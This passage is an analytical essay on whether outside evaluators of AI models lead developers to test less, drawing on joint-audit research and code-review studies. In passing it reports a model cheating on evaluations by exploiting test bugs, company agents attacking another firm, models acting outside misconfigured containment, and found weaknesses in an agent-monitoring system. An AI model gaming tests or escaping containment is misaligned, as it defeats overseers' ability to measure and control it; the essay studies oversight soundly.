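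*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

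The rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written changes, so some of the difference predates the technology. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review, but suggests that people may have used AI mainly for easy tasks.

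People don't necessarily skim the AI-written code they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. He et al. also found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same programmer in the same month.

### Do people read less carefully after a machine?

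All of this evidence concerns either code that AI wrote or a company where AI writing and AI reviewing increased together. Learning how people respond to an automated reviewer requires comparing reviews with and without one, as *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) did at a company that introduced an AI reviewer. The average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the effect varied between projects.

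*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes by themselves and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. On average, they accepted 89% of the problems ChatGPT had raised. They also concentrated on the parts of the code it had flagged, and may have overlooked problems elsewhere. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more trivial problems but did not find more of the serious ones. They did not save time either, according to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

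So the developers don't seem to have free-ridden in the usual sense of putting in less time. The machine's review changed where they looked, which can do similar harm if people and machines notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 suggestions by human reviewers with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many problems they had not mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

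With so little overlap, a machine and an attentive person should find much more together than either would alone. Suppose a person working alone would find five problems in a change and a machine would find three, one of which is also among the person's five. Together they would find seven. If the person instead starts from the machine's list and finds only two problems that aren't on it, the total is five, no more than the person would have found alone. A company could guard against this by hiding the machine's comments until the person has finished a first reading, although the person would then spend time on problems the machine had already found.

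## Whether outside testing of AI models reduces developers' own testing

An AI developer that knows outsiders will also test its model could test less itself, as an audit firm might in a joint audit. The temptation is greatest when outsiders look for the same flaws as the developer.

### Who tests a model before release

Developers do the broadest testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report published with its Claude Opus 5.5 model in September 2026, assesses whether the model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It also examines how the model handles harmful requests. One set of tests uses thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

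METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also tested Opus 5.5, but on a much smaller scale. Anthropic gave METR remote access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). METR set it five tasks and studied only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

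METR's narrow test didn't cover weapons or cyberattacks, so it gives Anthropic little reason to cut its own testing in those areas. If METR's work crowded out anything, it was probably Anthropic's own research on how much AI speeds up AI development.

Outside testers can also rely on developers' own tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test software. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if cheating counted as success. METR trusted neither figure, and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust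 formal oversight.

Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development. METR had already examined models before release in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment covered only one month.

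### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

The table shows four of the resulting arrangements. The terms for Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

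| Evaluator | Team and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early-stage review | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control | Can publish conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
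| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Will report to OpenAI and the public |

METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data or the model's architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction, though it can't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four chosen assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In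 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet the September promise. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to hide evidence from Apollo just because it looks bad.

None of these reported terms lets an evaluator delay a release. Publishing a worrying finding may put pressure on the company, but the company still decides whether to delay. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

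### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also test models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says their assessments of model capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in the company's systems.

The American body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, seven times CAISSI's annual allocation, though it may spend the money over several years. CAISSI has no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

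OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A developer might want this because a respected government tester makes its safety claims more credible, or because it would like somebody else to pay for some of the testing, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

One of CAISSI's projects may give developers little to rely on in place of their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI and that the makers keep out of models' training data. A developer that can't see the questions will struggle to tell which of its own tests they duplicate.

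Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the US government finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, but that companies take part voluntarily. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not judge how much testing it added.

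### What companies must do and what they have promised

In late September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to run those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Each company chooses its own auditor, which checks whether the company has adopted the controls, so the auditor's work needn't duplicate the company's tests of the models.

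The accord is not binding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt these measures. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still punish a company for breaking a public promise.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits, while California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would set up a register of AI auditors. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. That defence could reduce what developers stand to lose from flaws the certifier missed, and so weaken their reason to look for them.

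The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

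### When an extra tester makes detection worse

Suppose a developer working alone would find a given dangerous flaw 40% of the time, and an outside tester would find it 30% of the time. If the developer works just as hard after the tester joins, and the two miss flaws independently, at least one of them will find it 58% of the time.

But the outsider will catch some of what the developer misses, so in the earlier detection model a developer that bears the whole loss cuts its detection rate to

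0.40 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.28.

Together they then find the flaw 50% of the time (1 − 0.72 × 0.70). Crowding out removes almost half of the 18-point gain, but the outsider is still useful.

A bigger problem arises if the developer overestimates the outside tester. For example, the tester might find the flaw only 5% of the time, perhaps because it had ten days and a few tasks, while the developer still expects 30%.

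| Developer expects tester to find | Tester really finds | Developer finds | Together they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 58% |
| 30% | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 28% | 32% |
| 5% | 5% | 38% | 41% |

In the third row, adding a tester lowers detection below the 40% the developer would have achieved alone. Most of the drop occurs because the developer overestimates the tester. If it knew how weak the tester was, it would barely cut back. Once the developer has cut its own detection rate to 28%, the tester must find at least one in six flaws for the pair to reach 40%.

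The gain would also be smaller if the developer and the tester ran similar tests. If the tester finds every flaw the developer finds, the pair in the second row finds only 30% of the flaws, even though the tester is as good as the developer expected.

Legal protection for certified models could make matters even worse. If it halved the developer's expected loss, the developer would find the flaw 14% of the time and the outside tester would find it 30% of the time. Together they would find it 40% of the time, so the outside tester's work would only make up for the testing the developer had stopped doing.

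### Whether developers have cut back

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers test their models less when outsiders also test them. Measuring this would require records of the staff time and computing power that developers spend on testing each type of ability. Anthropic, for example, could check whether its testing of AI research abilities fell relative to its testing of cyber abilities after METR began examining AI research abilities. Such a fall would suggest that METR's work had crowded out Anthropic's own, unless something else had changed Anthropic's priorities.

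Most of the public evidence comes from cases in which outside work led developers to do more. Researchers from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier in the year, METR had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses.

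Outsiders have also influenced developers' tests and reports. In 2025, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on its gpt-oss models, and it later published details of OpenAI's follow-up. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) updated its review to anticipate the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

These examples count against the idea that developers just leave problems to outsiders. But a company could fix the flaws that outsiders find while searching less for flaws itself. Anthropic broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include scenarios based on real incidents. This is closer to evidence of extra effort, although the incidents may have prompted the change rather than any outside evaluator.

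Developers may also free-ride less when outsiders review the developers' own tests. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, so if OpenAI put less work into them, Transluce would have poor tests to criticise. The detection model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that two testers search separately for the same flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots among the purposes of outside assessments. An outsider that only confirms those claims is easier to treat as a substitute for internal work than one that looks for what the company has overlooked.

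Deeper access may also change what an outsider concludes. In its report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show that AI had brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with its conclusions. METR later investigated for longer and with deeper access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

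The two findings could both be true, because METR attributed most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier rate. Still, a company that had treated the ten-day test as a full check on its conclusion would have relied on it too much. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risks, so other researchers can't fully check that view either.

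Secrecy can be useful when it stops a developer from preparing for a particular test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's workings hidden from AVERI. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The method protects the test, but outsiders can't tell whether the results made Google do more testing or less.

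### Who checks the test set-up

Outside tests also need checking, because a badly configured test can let a model act outside the environment meant to contain it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the outside testing firm Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers and outside testers can easily confuse who is responsible for what in such a test. A developer may assume that a specialist firm has secured its own set-up, while the firm may assume that the developer has checked how the model will connect to that set-up. Each would then be relying on a check that the other had not made. The developer still controls access to the model, so it has reason to inspect the set-up before the test begins, even if it has hired a specialist.

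The incidents don't prove that anyone relied on the other side in this way, since a mistake can slip past two careful teams. But they do show a danger in several developers using the same tester, which makes outside testing less protective. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of a faulty set-up, all three would have one in only about one case in 8,000. If all three used an identical set-up from one supplier, they would all have the fault in one case in 20.

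### Bank depositors and aircraft inspectors

Deposit insurance provides clearer evidence that protecting people from losses can make them monitor less. American insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so somebody with $200,000 in a bank would lose nothing if it failed, while somebody with $1 million could lose up to $750,000. *Market discipline and deposit insurance* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga, 2004) compared countries and found that the interest rates banks paid depended less on how risky the banks were where governments explicitly insured deposits. This suggests that depositors there were less attentive to which banks were safe.

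But a large stake doesn't guarantee early or careful monitoring. About 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured before it failed in March 2023. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, but only after the bank had been building up risks for a long time. The US government then protected the uninsured deposits too, which may encourage large depositors elsewhere to check their banks even less.

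An outside test of an AI model protects the developer less than deposit insurance protects a depositor. If the model causes harm, the developer can still lose customers or face lawsuits, so it keeps more of its reason to test than an insured depositor keeps to monitor the bank. A legal defence for developers of certified models would bring their position closer to the depositor's.

American aircraft certification is an example of a government relying on a developer's testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of its checks. By 2018 it was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work, an FAA official told *The New York Times* in 2019. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a programme involving roughly 1,500 Boeing employees, or one FAA staff member for every 33 employees.

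Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A 2020 congressional investigation criticised both Boeing's conduct and the FAA's oversight. It cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who worked on certification reported undue pressure. These employees were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

The FAA's reliance on Boeing may not have been free-riding in the strict sense. The agency also lacked the staff and specialist knowledge to repeat every check, and Boeing withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software. We also can't tell from two crashes how many faults a less trusting regulator would have found, since the FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer.

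CAISSI could face a similar problem with AI developers, which have far more money than it does and know their models better. It couldn't realistically repeat all of a developer's tests on $10 million a year. It could instead rerun a random sample of them and add some of its own that the developer can't predict, so that the developer would still have a reason to do the rest of its testing properly.

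## How far joint-audit evidence carries over to AI testing

Nobody has measured whether AI developers test less when outsiders test too. The value of joint-audit evidence as a substitute depends on whether AI testing has the features that lead joint auditors to free-ride. The table compares joint audits and AI testing on seven of these features.

| Condition | Joint audit | AI testing | What the models predict | Have audit studies tested it? |
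|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Both firms sign one report | Usually separate, though the developer may edit or redact the outsider's | Separate reports on the same ground expose whoever missed a flaw, so both have more reason to look | No, joint auditors sign one report |
| Division of work | Fieldwork divided, with overlap mainly in the cross-review | Outsiders cover part of what the developer tests and add tests of their own | More overlap means more crowding out | Partly; French inspectors found weak cross-reviews |
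| Sight of each other's effort | Each firm reads parts of the other's file | Outsiders see what the developer shows them | Effort may rise if both commit in advance, but fall if one can move first and do little | Hardly |
| Stakes | The firms may divide the damages, and each risks its reputation | The developer risks customers and lawsuits; outsiders risk their reputation and future access | Dividing a loss weakens effort; a separate stake for the outsider does not reduce the developer's | Only indirectly, through changes in liability law |
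| Skill and access | Equal access, often unequal skill | The developer has far more of both | A weak checker adds little, and does harm if others overrate it | Partly; French studies of unequal pairs disagree |
| Choice and payment | The client chooses and pays both | The developer chooses private evaluators and pays some of them; governments fund their own | A checker that depends on the client reports fewer problems | No, the client paid both firms |
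| Standard of adequate work | Detailed auditing standards | None that everyone accepts | A standard restores effort if somebody can verify the work | Not directly; France and Denmark had different rules but also differed in other ways |

The difference in stakes suggests that developers will reduce their effort less than joint auditors do. Joint auditors may do less both because their work overlaps and because they share the loss if the audit fails. A developer normally still bears its full loss when an outsider also tests its model, so only the overlap gives it a reason to test less.

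Other differences are less reassuring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system of independent audits for leading AI companies but found no accepted criteria detailed enough to audit them against. There is also no agreement on how much a model must change before it must be reassessed. Inspectors of AI tests would therefore have to decide what counts as falling short before they could count deficient tests, as French inspectors could with joint audits.

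Outside evaluators may also depend on their clients more than audit firms do. DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients is harder for any one of them to influence, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. An evaluator that split its work equally among five of them would earn 20% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually treat 10% or 15% from one client as a threat to independence. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access to its next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without permission may lose access or face legal threats.

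### When the examined party is also an examiner

Joint auditors are two outsiders with the same task, whereas an AI developer is the party under examination and knows the model better than any outside examiner. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that developers may be better at drawing out what their models can do, but that they have a conflict of interest when a test might show that their product is dangerous.

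A company's internal auditors are in a more similar position. They work for the company, check its controls and report to its board, while external auditors decide how much of their work to trust. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), AI developers could have similar auditors, who would examine whether the company's model tests are valid, its security works and its managers follow its release rules.

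A developer's testing team produces the results that an internal auditor would check, so it isn't quite equivalent to an internal audit department. Brundage and colleagues compare a developer's published safety report to a company's financial statements, which makes the testing team more like the finance staff who prepare those statements. But with either testers or internal auditors, an outsider has a reason to do less because somebody inside the company has already looked for problems.

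External auditors do respond to that temptation. Journal of Accountancy's *External Auditors’ Reliance on Internal Auditors’ Work* (2001) summarises an experiment by Audrey Gramling. She gave audit managers a case with a planned number of hours and told them the plan was appropriate unless they chose to rely on work the client's internal auditors had already done. She described those auditors' competence as questionable. Managers cut the hours by 16% when the client wanted lower fees, and by 10% when it wanted a high-quality audit. A partner's stated emphasis on quality and scepticism did not offset the effect of the client's wish for lower fees.

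These managers would have cut 100 to 160 hours from a 1,000-hour audit because of internal auditors' work that they had reason to doubt. But the audit was hypothetical, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have missed more errors. It also can't show whether they would have cut more hours for more competent internal auditors, because all of them read about ones whose competence was doubtful.

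*The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* (2005), which used real working papers from one Big Four firm, found a different pattern. When the firm relied heavily on internal auditors, it moved some of its work from the end of the year to earlier months but did not significantly change the nature or amount of that work. These files are more realistic than a hypothetical case, but the firm chose when to rely on internal auditors, so the conditions were not assigned at random as they can be in an experiment.

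The kind of help may matter too. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, found that external audits cost less when internal auditors worked directly for the external auditor, but not when they handed over work they had already finished. Perhaps the external auditor has to recheck finished work, but can supervise internal auditors as they work. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator would save more effort by directing the developer's engineers than by reading their finished results.

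Outsiders who help plan insiders' work may trust it too much. In an experiment by Pike, Chui and colleagues (2016), 107 experienced auditors considered how much to rely on a client's internal auditors. Those who had helped plan the internal auditors' work relied on it more and rechecked less of it. They still relied on it more after learning of a problem that the client's controls should have prevented. An outside evaluator who suggests improvements to an AI developer's tests could likewise come to trust those tests too much.

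Share ownership is another reason for caution. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2016) found that external auditors charged more when internal auditors' pay depended on the company's performance, especially when that pay included shares or options. They attribute this to external auditors trusting those internal auditors less and doing more work themselves. Many AI experts own shares in the companies that build the models, so an outside evaluator has a similar reason to discount the developer's tests.

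### Does being checked make a company work harder?

All of these studies test whether the outsider relies on the insider. The worry about AI developers is the reverse, that they may leave testing to outsiders. There is less evidence on that, and some of it suggests that insiders put in more effort when outsiders are also checking.

In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large audit firms that inspect some of their own teams' audits. Teams could often predict which audits the inspectors would choose, and they put more effort into those. The extra effort made a good rating more likely, and there was some evidence that the clients' accounts improved that year.

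This need not contradict the free-riding models, because the inspectors were judging the team's work rather than looking for errors in a client's accounts alongside the team, so neglecting that work would have led to a worse rating. This makes it more plausible that a developer would take extra care when an evaluator reviews its tests, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI.

Predictability also has a drawback, because developers who know which areas outsiders will review may move staff there from areas that nobody will review. Testing could then improve in the reviewed areas while the total amount of testing stays the same.

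### The case for using the audit evidence

The free-riding models assume only that checking takes effort, that others share the benefit and that the checkers' work overlaps, none of which is specific to accounting. Evidence from other settings shows related behaviour. Unclear responsibility delayed code reviews at Meta, for example, and Dutch auditors were less sceptical when they expected a joint auditor than when they expected an internal review.

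AI testing also lacks many of the safeguards against free-riding that French auditors have, such as compulsory records of each cross-review and inspectors who read them. Despite these safeguards, French inspectors often find failings in joint audits, so AI developers and outside testers probably have similar problems.

Several authors treat financial auditing as a model for overseeing AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites it as a precedent for independent oversight, and claims that developers' evaluations of their own models are "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that would inspect AI auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of American listed companies. But they warn that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud and can turn into box-ticking. They also point out that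 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting, slightly more than the $25 million it paid for auditing.

These lessons are mainly about whether outsiders are honest, independent and thorough. They don't cover how a developer's own effort changes when outsiders arrive. Brundage and colleagues also praise food safety for having several independent layers of testing, so one layer can catch contamination that another misses. That benefit is smaller if a dairy tests its milk less because it expects the factory to test it again.

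Their plan does give a lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit when it needs several specialist firms. This should reduce free-riding among outsiders by making clear whose job the audit is. The arrangement is closer to a shared audit, with one signatory and several subcontractors, than to a joint audit.

### The case against

A sceptic could reply that developers have very little outside testing to rely on. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations testing advanced AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Outsiders rarely had more than a few weeks to examine a model and usually had far less computing power than its developer. Some evaluators have since gained months of access inside the companies, but no developer could sensibly hand over most of its testing to them.

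The developer also needs its own tests to learn whether a model in training is improving and whether customers can use the finished product, so much of its testing would continue even if outsiders took on more of the safety work. An audit firm has no comparable reason to examine a client's accounts.

Outsiders may also find different flaws than the developer does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluation draws on many more people, from more varied backgrounds, than a developer could employ. If so, outsiders' work overlaps less with the developer's, and both have less reason to cut back on testing.

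Finally, the joint-audit results are themselves uncertain, and applying them to AI adds a second source of doubt.

We can't use joint-audit estimates from France or Denmark to predict how many hours an AI developer will cut from its own testing, but the mechanisms carry over better. The shortage of outside testers protects against free-riding only temporarily, because that protection weakens as they gain staff and access. It doesn't help when a developer overestimates a small outside test, or when an outside tester runs out of time and relies on the developer's results.

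### Predictions that could fail

If free-riding matters in AI testing, it should leave traces that researchers could look for.

| Prediction | It fails if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test hours fall most in areas that government testers cover | Hours there hold steady or rise relative to other areas | Staff hours and computing power for each area, before and after the testers arrive |
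| The fall is smaller where each party publishes what it did | Publication makes no difference | The same records, with dated accounts of each party's tests |
| Developers cut back more when they expect more from the tester | Their effort doesn't vary with their expectations | Developers' private forecasts of what the tester will find, recorded in advance |
| Separate outside tests reduce a developer's effort, while reviews of its own tests increase it | Both kinds of outside work have the same effect | Hours for each area, with the kind of outside work assigned at random |
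| Outsiders with less time rely more on the developer's results, even weak ones | Reliance depends on the quality of the results but not on time | Outsiders' working papers, showing the evidence behind each conclusion |

A fall in hours here means a fall relative to what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a developer's testing for cyberattack risks grows from 1,000 to 1,200 hours after a government tester starts work on the same risks, while the developer's testing in areas without a government tester grows by 50%. Cyberattack testing might otherwise also have grown by 50%, to 1,500 hours, so the government tester may have crowded out 300 hours of the developer's testing.

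That comparison could easily mislead, because governments choose to test the areas that worry them most. Developers probably worry about the same areas and put more hours into them, which would hide any crowding out. To avoid this, a government tester that could cover only three of six suitable areas could choose them at random and announce the choice in advance. But five developers and six areas would give only 30 developer-area pairs, so researchers would need to repeat the exercise for several generations of models.

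Hours are also becoming a poorer measure of effort as developers automate their tests. A more direct method would be to plant known flaws in test copies of a model, tell the developer's team at random whether an outsider will also look, and count how many flaws the team finds. If the team's detection rate fell from 60% to 40% when it expected an outsider, about 100 planted flaws in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.
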